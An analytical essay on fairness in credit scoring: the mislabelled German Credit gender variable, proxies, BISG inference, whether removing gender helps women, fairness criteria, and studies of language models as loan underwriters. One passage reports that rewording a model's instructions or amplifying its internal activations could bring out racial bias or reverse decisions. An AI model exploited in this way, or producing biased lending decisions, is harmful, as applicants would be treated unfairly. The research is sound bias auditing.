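The figures for "women" and "men" in the German data do not describe those groups because they are based on wrong labels. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping showed that the documentation researchers relied on had mislabelled several columns, including the one that combines gender and marital status. A University of Iowa website still has a copy of the original labels. The table compares them with the corrected ones and gives the number of borrowers, based on percentages from Fabris and colleagues.

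| Code | Original label | Corrected label | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, divorced or separated | Man, divorced or separated | 50 |
| 2 | Woman, divorced, separated or married | Woman who is not single, or single man | 310 |
| 3 | Man, single | Man, married or widowed | 548 |
| 4 | Man, married or widowed | Woman, single | 92 |
| 5 | Woman, single | (no such code) | 0 |

Code 2 covers both single men and women who are not single, so nobody can recover the sex of the 310 borrowers with that code. In the calculation of V, all 310 count as women and the other 690 borrowers count as men, although 92 of those 690 are single women. The dataset could contain between 92 and 402 women, leaving aside widows, whom the corrected list doesn't clearly place. These data are therefore not enough to tell whether the bank's female customers repaid better or worse than its male customers.

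Comparing simple counts with the local population might have exposed the error in the documentation much earlier. According to the original labels, more than half of the borrowers were single men and none were single women. The labels for foreign workers were reversed, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers at this south German bank appeared to be German.

Researchers kept using the variable after the correction. Fabris and colleagues cite eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that treat sex as a protected attribute in German Credit. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) also treats it as one, although the survey was meant to help researchers choose suitable data. More recent examples, besides Hurlin and colleagues and De-Diego and colleagues, include *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool* (2024), *Be Intentional About Fairness!*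 (2025) and *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025).

The practice continued in 2026. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) includes sex among the dataset's three protected variables. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) justifies the choice of sex by citing European and German anti-discrimination law. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) builds its male group partly from the category "male single", although the corrected documentation lists those men as married or widowed.

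The error may persist partly because people work from simplified copies of the data that leave out the combined code. *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, for example, used a preprocessed copy from Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets, in which gender was already a separate column.

Fabris and colleagues advise fairness researchers not to use this variable and call experiments that rely on it "noisy at best". Such experiments can still show that a method narrows the gap between two groups of borrowers, because an algorithm works the same way whatever its user calls the groups, but they can't show how the method affects women. Researchers who want to study gender can use other data, such as a larger Taiwanese credit-card dataset that records sex separately.

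### Columns that reveal gender together

A bank whose gender column is reliable can use V to look for proxies. Hurlin and colleagues calculated it for each column in the German data, once with gender and once with default. A column that scores high on both is a likely proxy, because it carries information about gender and helps a credit model predict default. They found no such column. Yet when they trained models without gender, a neural network and a decision tree with slightly altered settings still approved the two groups at significantly different rates. In the tree, giving every borrower the same value in the telephone column made the difference insignificant, even though that column was only weakly related to gender and default.

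Hurlin and colleagues attribute such results to combinations of columns. An applicant's income, sector and employment history, for example, might together reveal gender. This is plausible, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. Their gender variable is the faulty one, and they tested the models on the same loans they had used for training. The two groups also have different default rates, so even a model that used no proxy for gender and predicted every outcome correctly would approve them at different rates.

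A hypothetical bank with 200 female and 200 male customers shows more clearly how a combined proxy works:

| Customers | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Children, part-time job | 80 | 20 |
| Children, full-time job | 20 | 80 |
| No children, part-time job | 20 | 80 |
| No children, full-time job | 80 | 20 |

Half of the women and half of the men have children, and half of each group works part-time. Cramér's V between gender and either column is therefore zero. But anyone who knows both whether a customer has children and whether they work part-time can guess the customer's gender correctly 80% of the time.

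An analyst can find such combinations by training a model to predict gender. The analyst fits it on some of the customers, using every column that the credit model will use except gender. Its AUC on the remaining customers measures how well it distinguishes women from men. An AUC near 0.5 suggests that this model extracted little information about gender from the columns. An AUC of 0.9 means that a credit model could infer most customers' gender if that helped it predict default.

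In the example, a logistic regression that simply adds up the effects of children and working hours would have an AUC of 0.5, and the analyst might conclude that there was no proxy. A tree that splits on both would reach 0.8, so it is sensible to try a model at least as flexible as the credit model. The analyst can then remove one column at a time and retrain to see which ones contribute. This can still miss a proxy if two columns carry much the same information, since the model can use one in place of the other.

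A high AUC doesn't show that the credit model will treat women unfairly. The columns that reveal gender may have almost no effect on the estimated probability of default, or they may predict default well for both sexes.

Le Quy and colleagues instead used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which an arrow joins two variables if one depends directly on the other. A chain of arrows can show an indirect connection, such as one from gender to default through job tenure. If any path leads from a sensitive attribute to the outcome, Le Quy and colleagues infer that the dataset is biased with respect to that attribute. This goes too far, because a path may simply mean that women and men really do repay at different rates. They are more persuasive when they warn that the obvious remedy, removing every column that correlates with a sensitive attribute, could leave the lender with data of little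 use for predicting default.

### The input accountability test

Many useful columns are related to gender to some degree, so lenders need a way to decide which ones to keep. In 2021 Bartlett and colleagues proposed the input accountability test for this purpose. Under this test, a variable may differ between women and men only as far as the lender's legitimate aim, such as predicting default, can explain the difference.

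The lender first runs a regression that splits the variable into a part that default explains and a leftover part, called the residual. It then tests whether the residual correlates with gender. If the correlation is statistically significant, the lender drops the variable.

Hurlin and colleagues describe the regression the other way round, with the variable predicting default and the test applied to the part of default that the variable does not explain. That version would be much stricter. If women default less often than men, any variable that did not account for the whole difference would fail, even a column of random numbers.

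The earlier example of the bank with 1,000 customers shows how the test works when the lender splits the variable. The bank's model used only job tenure. Among customers who repaid, 59% of the women had short tenure (141 of 237), compared with 31% of the men (220 of 700). Among defaulters, the figures were 69% and 60%. Women therefore had short tenure more often than men with the same repayment record, so the variable fails the test. This seems right, because 6% of women with short tenure defaulted, compared with 12% of men with short tenure. But if the bank drops the variable, every customer gets the overall default estimate of 6.3%. At a cut-off of 9%, the bank then approves everyone, including the 250 men with short tenure, whose default rate is 12%.

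Job tenure would also fail the test if short tenure meant a 12% default rate for both sexes. Among borrowers who repaid, 58% of women would still have short tenure, compared with 31% of men. The gap would remain because repayment is a crude measure of risk. Most high-risk borrowers repay anyway, so knowing who repaid doesn't account for all the legitimate information in the variable. A lender applying the test would have to discard a variable that predicts default equally well for women and men.

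Testing one variable at a time also misses proxies formed by a combination of variables. Children and working hours could each pass the test, although together they reveal gender. The result also depends on the size of the dataset. A trivial correlation of 0.01 is statistically significant with 100,000 customers, whereas a correlation of 0.05 is not significant with 1,000. Because the test relies on repayment records, it is subject to the selective labels problem.

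### When the lender never recorded gender or race

All these checks require the lender to know which group each person belongs to, and often it doesn't. Caire and Fernandez Vidal cite a Federal Reserve study which found that, because of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, datasets have rarely included both credit histories and demographic characteristics. When an attribute is missing, analysts estimate it from other information, as Blattner and Nelson did for race and ethnicity.

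For gender, the obvious clue is the first name. Birth records show how many girls and boys received each name. Suppose that in a population with equal numbers of women and men, 95% of the people with a certain name are women. An applicant with that name is probably a woman, but how probably depends on who applies to the lender. If only 20% of applicants are women, Bayes' rule gives the odds that this one is a woman:

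(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.20 / 0.80) = 4.75

Odds of 4.75 to 1 correspond to a probability of 83%. An analyst who used 95% would count too many women among the applicants. The gender associated with a name also varies by place and time. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany, so it helps to know where and when someone was born. Inferring gender from names works badly for names that are rare in the records, which are often immigrants' names, and it can't identify people whose gender differs from the one on their birth record.

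For race and ethnicity in the United States, a common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with their address. Census data show how people with each surname describe their race, and how many members of each group live in each neighbourhood. The formula is

P(group | surname, place) = P(group | surname) × P(place | group) / S

where S is the sum of the same product over all groups, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

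Suppose a country has 200 million white and 40 million Black adults and no other groups. An applicant has a surname whose holders are 60% white and 40% Black, and lives in a neighbourhood with 200 white and 160 Black adults. The neighbourhood therefore holds one in a million of the country's white adults and four in a million of its Black adults. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black (leaving out the millionths, which cancel). The probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 1.6 / 2.2, or 73%. Most people with the surname and most people in the neighbourhood are white, but Black people make up only a sixth of the country, so both the surname and the address are evidence that the applicant is Black. The formula assumes that, within each group, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

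### How errors in the estimates affect the measured gap

Analysts use such probabilities in two main ways, either of which can give the wrong answer. They can assign each person to the more likely group, or they can use the probabilities as weights, so that someone with an 80% chance of being Black counts as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two neighbourhoods. In the first, 80% of applicants are Black and 20% are white. In the second, 20% are Black and 80% are white. The analyst knows these shares but not any individual's race. The table gives the gap between the approval rates of white and Black applicants in percentage points.

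| How the lender decides | True gap | Assigning the likelier group | Weighting by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 60% of Black and 80% of white applicants in both places | 20 | 12 | 7 |
| Approves 60% in the mostly Black place and 80% in the other, whatever the applicant's race | 12 | 20 | 12 |

In the first case, both methods understate the gap because each neighbourhood contains people from both groups. Weighting does worse because it gives everyone in a neighbourhood the same weights, so it can't detect that the lender treats Black and white neighbours differently, which is the pattern direct discrimination would produce.

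In the second case, assigning each applicant to the more likely group overstates the gap because it counts Black applicants from the mostly white neighbourhood as white, and they have a higher approval rate than other Black applicants. This could easily happen with real data if Black people in mostly white areas have higher incomes. Weighting gives the right answer here because approval doesn't depend on race within a neighbourhood.

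Errors in guessing gender from first names are probably less related to income than errors in guessing race from addresses. If the gender errors are unrelated to approval, they make the measured gap between men's and women's approval rates too small. Suppose a lender approves 60% of women and 80% of men, and a list of names gives the wrong gender for 10% of each. With equal numbers of women and men, the measured gap is 16 percentage points instead of 20. With 250 women and 750 men, it is only 14.3, because 75 of the 300 people the list labels as women are men. Having far fewer women than men in the data can make unfair treatment of women harder to detect.

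A lender that knows the true gender of some of its customers can correct for this. In the second example, women make up 75% of the people labelled as women and 3.6% of those labelled as men, a difference of 0.714. Dividing the measured gap of 14.3 points by 0.714 gives the true gap of 20 points. The correction works only if the customers whose gender is known are typical of the rest and the labelling errors are unrelated to approval.

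## Why removing gender from the data does not make decisions neutral

The simplest way to keep a model from discriminating against women seems to be to delete the gender column before training it. When customers accused the Apple Card of sexism in 2019, Goldman Sachs replied that "we do not know your gender or marital status", a statement quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*. The reasoning behind that reply has two premises:

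1. A model that cannot see gender cannot act on it.
2. A decision that does not act on gender is fair.

If both are true, a blind model's decisions are fair.

The first premise is true only in the sense that changing the gender on an application, and nothing else, cannot change the decision, because a blind model has no weight for gender. But other columns may carry the same information. At the hypothetical bank with 400 customers, knowing whether someone had children and worked part-time was enough to guess their gender correctly 80% of the time. If that bank's female customers repaid better, a flexible model would learn to give lower risk estimates to people with combinations common among women. Even without a gender column, it would then treat most women differently from most men.

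The job-tenure example casts doubt on the second premise. Without using gender, the blind model leads the bank to refuse 150 women with short tenure, although their actual default rate of 6% is below the bank's 9% cut-off. An aware model that can combine gender with tenure estimates 6% for these women and 12% for the men with short tenure, so the bank approves the women. Even a logistic regression that only adds a single weight for gender estimates 7.0% for the women and 11.4% for the men, which leads to the same decisions.

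Supporters of removing gender from the data can object that the gender-aware model is unfair to men. Of the 250 men with short tenure, 220 would repay, and the bank refuses them while approving women with identical forms. This objection is serious, but it depends on one particular idea of fairness, that identical forms deserve identical treatment, and it doesn't make the gender-blind model's estimates accurate for women.

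### What leaving out gender does to the other weights

Removing a variable from a regression changes the weights on the variables that remain, an effect known as omitted-variable bias. Suppose that default really follows this linear model:

y = a + bx + cg + e

Here y is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, x is 1 for short tenure, and g is 1 for a woman. The last term, e, is everything else, and averages zero for each combination of tenure and gender. A blind model has to do without g. But gender is related to tenure, so g can be written as a straight-line function of x plus a remainder u that is uncorrelated with x:

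g = d₀ + dx + u

The number d is the share of women among people with short tenure minus the share of women among people with long tenure. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

y = (a + cd₀) + (b + cd)x + (cu + e)

With enough data, the blind regression therefore gives tenure a weight of b + cd instead of b. The bias, cd, is the effect of gender multiplied by the association between gender and tenure.

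This example keeps the same numbers of women and men with each length of tenure but changes the default rates. Men with long tenure default at 6%, short tenure adds 6 percentage points for everyone, and being a woman subtracts 4. Women make up 37.5% of the people with short tenure and 16.7% of those with long tenure, so d is 0.208 and the bias is −0.83 percentage points.

| Customers | Actual default rate | Blind model's estimate |
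|---|---|---|
| Men, long tenure | 6% | 5.3% |
| Women, long tenure | 2% | 5.3% |
| Men, short tenure | 12% | 10.5% |
| Women, short tenure | 8% | 10.5% |

The blind model adds 5.2 points for short tenure instead of 6, because short tenure is now also a weak sign that the customer is a woman and therefore safer. This proxy helps women, but it is too weak to replace the missing information on gender. At a cut-off of 9%, the bank still refuses women with short tenure, even though their true risk is 8%.

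The model overestimates a woman's risk by 4 points multiplied by the share of men among people who gave the same answer. The overestimate is 2.5 points for short tenure and 3.3 for long tenure, so it is largest for women whose answers are most typical of men. If tenure were unrelated to gender, the model would give it the correct weight but would still overestimate every woman's risk.

### Car loans with and without gender

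The European car loans that Andreeva and Matuszyk studied resemble this example. Women made up 27% of the borrowers and defaulted less often, at 1.3% compared with 1.8% for men. The formula for the bias is exact only for a linear model, but the weights in their logistic regression moved in the direction it predicts when they removed gender:

| Answer on the form | Weight in the aware model | Weight in the blind model |
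|---|---|---|
| Typically female occupation | −0.511 | −0.611 |
| Widowed | +1.174 | +1.021 |
| Divorced | +1.963 | +1.842 |
| Typically male occupation | −0.271 | −0.224 |

Widowed and divorced borrowers in these data were more often women, and being widowed or divorced counted less heavily against applicants in the model without gender than in the model that included it. Typically female occupations also counted more in an applicant's favour, and typically male occupations counted less.

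Removing gender made almost no difference to accuracy. On the loans held back for testing, the AUC was 0.8901 with gender and 0.8898 without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A lender looking only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either model. But the models would refuse different people. Andreeva and Matuszyk compared refusals among unmarried customers, since in married couples it is usually the husband who applies. If the bank refused 60% of this group, the results would be:

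| Model | Women refused | Men refused |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 54% | 65% |
| Aware | 45% | 71% |

A model can change its decisions on many borderline applicants with little effect on how well it ranks defaulters above repayers overall. The model without gender data still refuses fewer women than men, so removing gender doesn't produce equal outcomes. The size of the effect in practice is uncertain, because a lender whose customers default 1.7% of the time is unlikely to refuse 60% of them, and everyone in the data had already been approved once.

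A lender could also remove the proxies for gender, but this may not help women. When Andreeva and Matuszyk removed marital status, income and occupation along with gender, the AUC fell to 0.8813. Also removing the number of children reduced it to 0.8789. The loss is too large to be chance, but it is only about one point of AUC, and some regulators might consider that acceptable. Where women are the safer group, a model without gender can reflect their lower risk only through proxies, so removing the proxies could make women's estimates worse.

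The same study shows that the job-tenure example is realistic. In separate models for each sex, holding a job for one to four years rather than more than seven multiplied the odds of default by 3.9 for men and 2.0 for women. Being single rather than married multiplied them by 5.4 for men and 2.3 for women. Because there were nearly three men for every woman, a single set of weights ends up closer to the men's pattern. Separate models raised the AUC among women from 0.794 to 0.806, but this improvement is uncertain because the test data contained only 55 women who defaulted.

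### Simulating three kinds of law

The most direct study of what blindness does to women is by Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*. They took public data on more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, an international online lender, and built models under three sets of rules. Smith School of Business' *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (2022) defines them as follows:

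- In the first regime, the lender may collect gender and use it in its models. The researchers give Singapore as an example.
- In the second, the lender may collect gender but may not use it as an input for individual decisions, as in the European Union.
- In the third, the lender may neither collect nor use it, as in the United States.

The training data were about 80% men and 20% women. An INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers describes this split as the global average for past borrowers, not a feature of Home Credit's own customers. In Ivey Business School's *An Interview with Stephanie Kelley*, the lead researcher explains that removing gender from the data hurts women in this setting because they are both the better credit risks and the minority. If most borrowers were women, a model without gender data would treat the average applicant more like a woman, and the harm to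 women should shrink.

With this mix, hiding gender increased discrimination by a factor of nearly 2.8 and reduced profit by about 0.25%. The discrimination figure is based on positive predictive value, normally the share of approved applicants who go on to repay. A gap on this measure is hard to interpret because it can arise even when both sexes face the same cut-off. The effect on refusals is clearer. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* reports a simulation in which letting the lender use gender reduced women's rejection rate by 30 to 50% and left men's unchanged. In the car-loan comparison, by contrast, fewer men were approved when the model included gender, because the bank refused a fixed 60% of applicants and each extra woman it approved displaced a man. The lender in the simulation could make more loans.

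Kelley and colleagues found that machine-learning models discriminated less than logistic regression and were more accurate and profitable. They attribute the harm from removing gender in logistic regression to omitted-variable bias. In machine learning, they think it comes from how developers train the model. Developers build new variables from existing ones, choose which to keep, and decide how complex the model may become. All these choices can change when gender is missing. For example, a developer who can't see gender can't build a variable that compares an applicant's work experience with the average for women. Developers may also drop a useful variable because it predicts default only in combination with gender.

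The researchers also tested ways for a lender to reduce the harm without giving its model the applicant's recorded gender. An earlier working paper, as summarised by de Oliveira and Ruiz (2021), in *Why Talking about ethics is not enough*, gave these results:

| Method | Change in discrimination | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the number of women in the training data | −2.6% | +0.04% |
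| Reduce the number of men in the training data | −9.4% | −0.06% |
| Use gender to choose the model's settings, but not as an input | −24.6% | −0.11% |
| Predict each applicant's gender and use the prediction | −62.1% | +0.01% |

The published study also ranks predicted gender first. According to INSEAD Knowledge, using it reduced discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. The lender trains a second model to predict gender in a country where it may collect that data, then applies the model to customers elsewhere. The predictions were up to 91% accurate, but if four out of five borrowers are men, guessing "man" every time would be 80% accurate. Rebalancing had a much smaller effect and, as in the job-tenure example, also leads the lender to approve men who are too risky.

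Predicted gender succeeded even though the prediction uses only information that the blind model already has. In principle, a blind model could infer just as much about gender, but it learns from defaults, which are scarce and hard to predict, while the model that predicts gender learns from recorded gender. The blind models in this study evidently did not reconstruct gender well enough to help women, who did worse as a result. The first premise was therefore closer to the truth here than critics of blindness usually allow.

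Adding gender as one more input may not be enough. MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019) reports preliminary results from a bank in the Dominican Republic, based on 20,000 low-income people. A model trained only on the women gave 93% of them more credit than a combined model that included gender. Half of the people were women, so a shortage of women can't be the reason. Sean Higgins, one of the researchers, said that women had different credit histories and repaid differently. Still, 93% is surprisingly high, because a logistic regression with a weight for gender already matches women's average default rate in its training data. The number needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

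### Whether leaked information about gender is harmful

The Taiwanese credit-card audit *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* treats the presence of proxies for gender, which it calls leakage, as proof of hidden bias. It tested twelve combinations of data and model on 30,000 customers, using two types of model (logistic regression and boosted trees), three ways of handling the shortage of defaults, and data with or without personal details such as age and marital status. All twelve passed the standard fairness tests, with nearly equal approval rates and error rates for women and men.

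The audit then used other models to predict gender from the remaining columns. The best had an AUC of 0.65. Age and marital status were the most informative personal details, and the credit limit and latest bill were the most informative financial columns. The paper concludes that the credit models discriminate through these proxies and that the usual fairness tests do not detect it.

The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. An AUC of 0.65 is a fairly weak signal, and a column that reveals gender, such as the credit limit, may still predict default equally well for both sexes. Leakage may even help women, as the Home Credit results suggest. Showing harm would require evidence that women defaulted less often than the models predicted, or that the bank refused more women without a good reason. Nearly equal approval rates make the second possibility less likely but don't rule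 out the first, because if women repay better, equal rates could mean that they face a stricter standard.

Research on language models, which learn from large amounts of text, shows even more clearly that a model can contain information without using it in its decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested a language model on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White. The model approved both groups at the same rate, but the two versions produced different patterns of activity inside it, and the difference grew as the model processed the text. When the researchers amplified that difference at certain stages, they could reverse almost all decisions of some types. A hostile user could also bring out racial bias by rewording the instructions. The racial information inside the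 model did no harm in the ordinary test, but it made the model easier to misuse or to spoil by later training.

### A more flexible model or a reconstructed identity

Lenders increasingly replace logistic regression with machine learning, which may widen gaps between groups in two ways. A flexible model might reconstruct a borrower's race or gender from other variables, which economists call triangulation. Or it might capture the true relationship between finances and default more accurately, in a way that happens to favour one group. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these explanations using US mortgages in *Predictably Unequal?*.

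Slides from a 2023 talk by Fuster and colleagues illustrate the problem with a straight line and a curve. To put numbers on it, suppose that equal numbers of borrowers have low, medium and high values of some financial variable, and that race makes no difference to risk once this variable is known:

| Value of the variable | Actual default rate | Straight-line model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|
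| Low | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Medium | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| High | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Switching to the flexible model raises the estimates for people at both ends and lowers them for people in the middle. If minority borrowers are more often at the two ends, they lose on average and the majority gains. This happens only because the flexible model corrects the straight line's errors, some of which had favoured the minority, and not because it identifies anyone's race.

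The same curve could come from triangulation. Suppose risk rises in a straight line within each group but is higher for the minority at every value of the variable. If the minority is concentrated at both ends of its range, a value at either end is a sign of belonging to the minority, and a flexible model without race as an input will raise its risk estimates there. Who gains and who loses would look the same in both cases.

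Adding race to the models distinguishes the two explanations. If the flexible model does better only because it infers race from other data (triangulation), a simple model that is given race should do as well. If it does better because the true relationship is curved, the simple model will still do worse, even with race included. From this kind of comparison, Fuster and colleagues attribute the changes primarily to flexibility. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning, and that it widened the differences in interest rates both between groups and within them.

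In a column for VoxEU, the researchers reported that machine learning helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages but made borrowers' interest rates more unequal. The findings concern race and may not apply to gender. But if they are right, a rule that somehow prevented models from reconstructing race would leave most of the new inequality in place.

### The Apple Card as a hard case

The Apple Card is a hard case because the bank's model did not use gender and the regulator's evidence favoured the bank, yet the complaint still seems to have some merit. David Heinemeier Hansson, the entrepreneur whose complaint started the controversy, said his wife had a better credit score than he did. Within days, MIT Technology Review suggested that the algorithm had probably learned from past data in which women received less credit.

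INSEAD Knowledge says the New York regulator found no unlawful discrimination in 2021 because the company had not used gender data, but the regulator had also compared women and men with equivalent credit characteristics. Such a comparison is good evidence against direct discrimination, because if the bank had been marking women down, they would have done worse than men with the same records. But a model that doesn't use gender will pass this test almost automatically, provided that the comparison covers the variables it uses. The bank in the job-tenure example would pass, since it refuses women and men with short tenure alike. The test can't detect that short tenure means a different risk for each group, which requires repayment records broken down by gender.

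The regulator's finding does not settle whether a model that ignores gender underrates wives with thin credit files. If people with thin files are equally risky regardless of gender, the bank's estimate for a wife with few accounts in her name may be as good as the data allow, even if her limit is low because of how the couple divided their paperwork. If wives with thin files repay better than husbands with thin files, the model underrates her, and one that used gender would offer her a higher limit. Neither the complaints nor the comparison of similar applicants shows which is true.

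### Language models as underwriters

A bank's own scoring model learns about women only from the bank's records, but a language model used to assess loan applications has already picked up associations with women and men from text written by other people. Deleting the gender column from the bank's data does not remove those associations. Tripathy and Buckmann note that lenders don't normally use language models as stand-alone credit models, because ordinary models usually predict default better from tables of figures. Lenders are more likely to combine the two, for instance by using a language model to extract information from documents.

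In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 models from 12 developers to rate applications for a $10,000 loan. Every applicant had the same income, savings, debts and credit score, but their gender, race, age, citizenship and education varied. On a scale from 0 to 100, women scored 0.53 points higher than men on average, and 16 of the 18 models favoured women. White men without degrees had the lowest average score of the eight combinations of gender, race and education, almost three points below Black women with degrees.

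These small gaps would matter only for applicants close to the cut-off, but they support hiding gender from such a model, which could not have reacted to gender if the prompt had not mentioned it. In the car loans, a lower estimate for women at least reflected a difference in those borrowers' repayment. The language models had no repayment records for this lender's customers, so nothing in the test justified giving women a higher score.

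Other tests give mixed results. *MASCA* (2025), which describes a credit-assessment system made up of several language models, reports that changing the applicant from male to female altered 14 of 115 decisions and lowered accuracy from 65% to 58%. Removing gender lowered accuracy further, to 51%, which the paper attributes to correlated features. That explanation is doubtful because those features were also present before gender was removed, and language models can give different answers after small changes in wording. The paper would need to show how much the decisions vary when the application stays the same. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) used a language model on credit data without first training it on examples. The gap between the sexes in favourable predictions was 8.7 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for a conventional model, and the language model was also less accurate.

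The largest gaps come from a test of race. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) stated the applicant's race and found larger differences than those in historical lending. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) left race out in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They took 8,373 real US mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and showed two versions of each to four small language models. The applicant's finances were identical in both, but one version described the original neighbourhood and the other described a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level.

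Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood versions clearly more often. In the worst case, one model refused 54.7% of the versions with Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 34.0% of those with White neighbourhoods. The fourth model showed almost no gap in its decisions, but gave more reasons for refusing the minority versions. One model cited credit history more often for the minority versions, although the applications contained no credit history.

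This is strong evidence that removing an applicant's race is not enough, but the proxy was obvious because each application stated the percentage of minority residents in the neighbourhood. A lender could delete that line, and the experiment doesn't show how well these models would infer race from a postcode, for example. The applications also lacked credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood, and the models were much smaller than the leading ones.

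Telling a model to ignore neighbourhood demographics is a poor substitute for removing them. When Agarwal and colleagues gave models this instruction, one model's average gap fell from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but another's rose slightly, from 4.1 to 4.6. Asking the first model to act as a fair-lending examiner widened its gap to 14.1 points. The researchers caution that the instructions may have been less effective because they did not use the prompt format on which most of the models had been trained.

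### The best case for blindness

Leaving gender out of a model doesn't make its decisions neutral, but one advantage is that it is easy to check. An examiner can read the list of inputs and see whether gender is on it. If the model uses gender, the examiner has to work out how, and whether the lender's data justify it. Andrew Selbst, a law professor quoted by MIT Technology Review, worries that allowing lenders to use gender and race would let bad actors discriminate in ways that are very hard to police. He also fears that models built around two genders could harm transgender and non-binary people.

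Removing gender from a model also blocks open prejudice. The biased Chilean loan officers favoured men even after learning that women repaid better, which they could do because they knew who was applying. A manager with the same attitude could build a penalty for women into a model that uses gender and defend it by citing past data selectively. If the model didn't use gender, the manager would have to find a proxy for it and explain why the lender needed that proxy.

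A blind model's most important advantage is that it treats people with identical files alike. In the car-loan example, the aware model rated a single man as riskier than a woman with the same answers, though he had done nothing to deserve it. The Finnish tribunal objected to similar treatment when a lender refused a man credit partly because other men had defaulted. This advantage will persuade people who think applicants should answer only for their own conduct, although a blind model also judges applicants by the behaviour of others who gave similar answers.

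Much of the case against removing gender also depends on women being the better credit risks. If men were the better risks in the job-tenure example, the model that uses gender would approve men with short tenure and refuse women with short tenure. A model that uses another sensitive attribute would likewise disadvantage any group that defaults more often, even if past discrimination is the reason it does. Using the attribute would still improve accuracy in these cases, but it would no longer help a disadvantaged group. People who support using gender because it helps women get loans would have to decide whether they still support it when it has the opposite effect.

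These arguments justify keeping gender out of the decision, but not deleting it from the lender's records. A lender can leave gender out of its model and still use it afterwards to check whether women default less often than predicted. Kelley and colleagues recommend that lenders be able to collect such data at least for this purpose. If the bank in the job-tenure example had deleted its gender column, it would see only that customers with short tenure default 9.75% of the time, and its model would appear exactly right.

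## Comparing approvals and errors between groups

A lender that keeps gender in its records but out of its model can compare how its decisions turn out for women and men. Hurlin and colleagues count more than twenty definitions of fairness in the machine-learning literature. Four of the most common compare approval rates, but among different sets of people. In the job-tenure example, where the bank approves everyone with long tenure and refuses everyone else, they give these results:

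| Criterion | Applicants compared | Women approved | Men approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Everyone | 100 of 250 (40.0%) | 500 of 750 (66.7%) |
| Conditional statistical parity | Long tenure | 100 of 100 | 500 of 500 |
| | Short tenure | 0 of 150 | 0 of 250 |
| Equal opportunity | Would repay | 96 of 237 (40.5%) | 480 of 700 (68.6%) |
| Equalised odds | Would repay | as above | as above |
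| | Would default | 4 of 13 (30.8%) | 20 of 50 (40.0%) |

The example supplies everyone's repayment record. A real lender would have to estimate the last three rows because of selective labels.

### Statistical parity and its conditional form

Statistical parity requires equal approval rates:

P(approved | woman) = P(approved | man)

Under this standard, being a woman should not change a person's chance of getting a loan. The bank's approval rates for women and men differ by 26.7 percentage points.

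The gap would be the same if short tenure meant a 12% default rate for both sexes and every estimate were right, so it can't show whether the model is wrong about women. To reach parity in that case, the bank could approve 67 of the women with short tenure. About eight of them would default, and the bank would still refuse men with the same form and the same risk. Hurlin and colleagues warn that parity can discriminate against individual men in this way, and that a default may harm the borrower far more than a refusal would have.

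Conditional statistical parity compares like with like. It requires equal approval rates among women and men who share certain characteristics, written x:

P(approved | woman, x) = P(approved | man, x)

These characteristics might be income, employment and credit history. The New York regulator made this kind of comparison in the Apple Card case. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues prefer this measure to the alternatives because it adjusts for relevant circumstances and works better with data that cover only approved applicants.

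Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the characteristics. Hurlin and colleagues suggest either using the variables that matter most for creditworthiness or grouping similar applicants with a clustering algorithm. If the analyst compares people with the same job tenure, the bank in the example passes, although its model overestimates the risk of women with short tenure. Car insurance has the same problem. Women have fewer serious accidents than men with the same driving record, so charging both the same price overcharges women. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues acknowledge that using the measure also means accepting the chosen characteristics as legitimate, even if past discrimination shaped them.

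### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

Equal opportunity looks only at people who would repay:

P(approved | would repay, woman) = P(approved | would repay, man)

On this view, someone who would repay a loan deserves one and should have the same chance of getting it whatever their gender. Among applicants who would repay, the bank approves 40.5% of women and 68.6% of men.

A bank could meet this standard while treating women carelessly, by keeping its rule for men and approving 68.6% of women at random. Women who would repay would then have the same chance of approval as men who would repay. But 68.6% of the women who would default would also get loans, compared with 40% of the men who would default. The bank could instead close the gap without helping any women, by randomly approving only 295 of the 500 men with long tenure.

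Equalised odds rules out the careless policy by adding a second condition:

P(approved | would default, woman) = P(approved | would default, man)

The bank must now recognise reliable borrowers equally well in both groups, and unreliable borrowers equally well in both groups. Overall approval rates may still differ if one group repays more often. Hurlin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann that recommends this kind of criterion for credit scoring because wrongly approving an applicant and wrongly refusing one have different costs.

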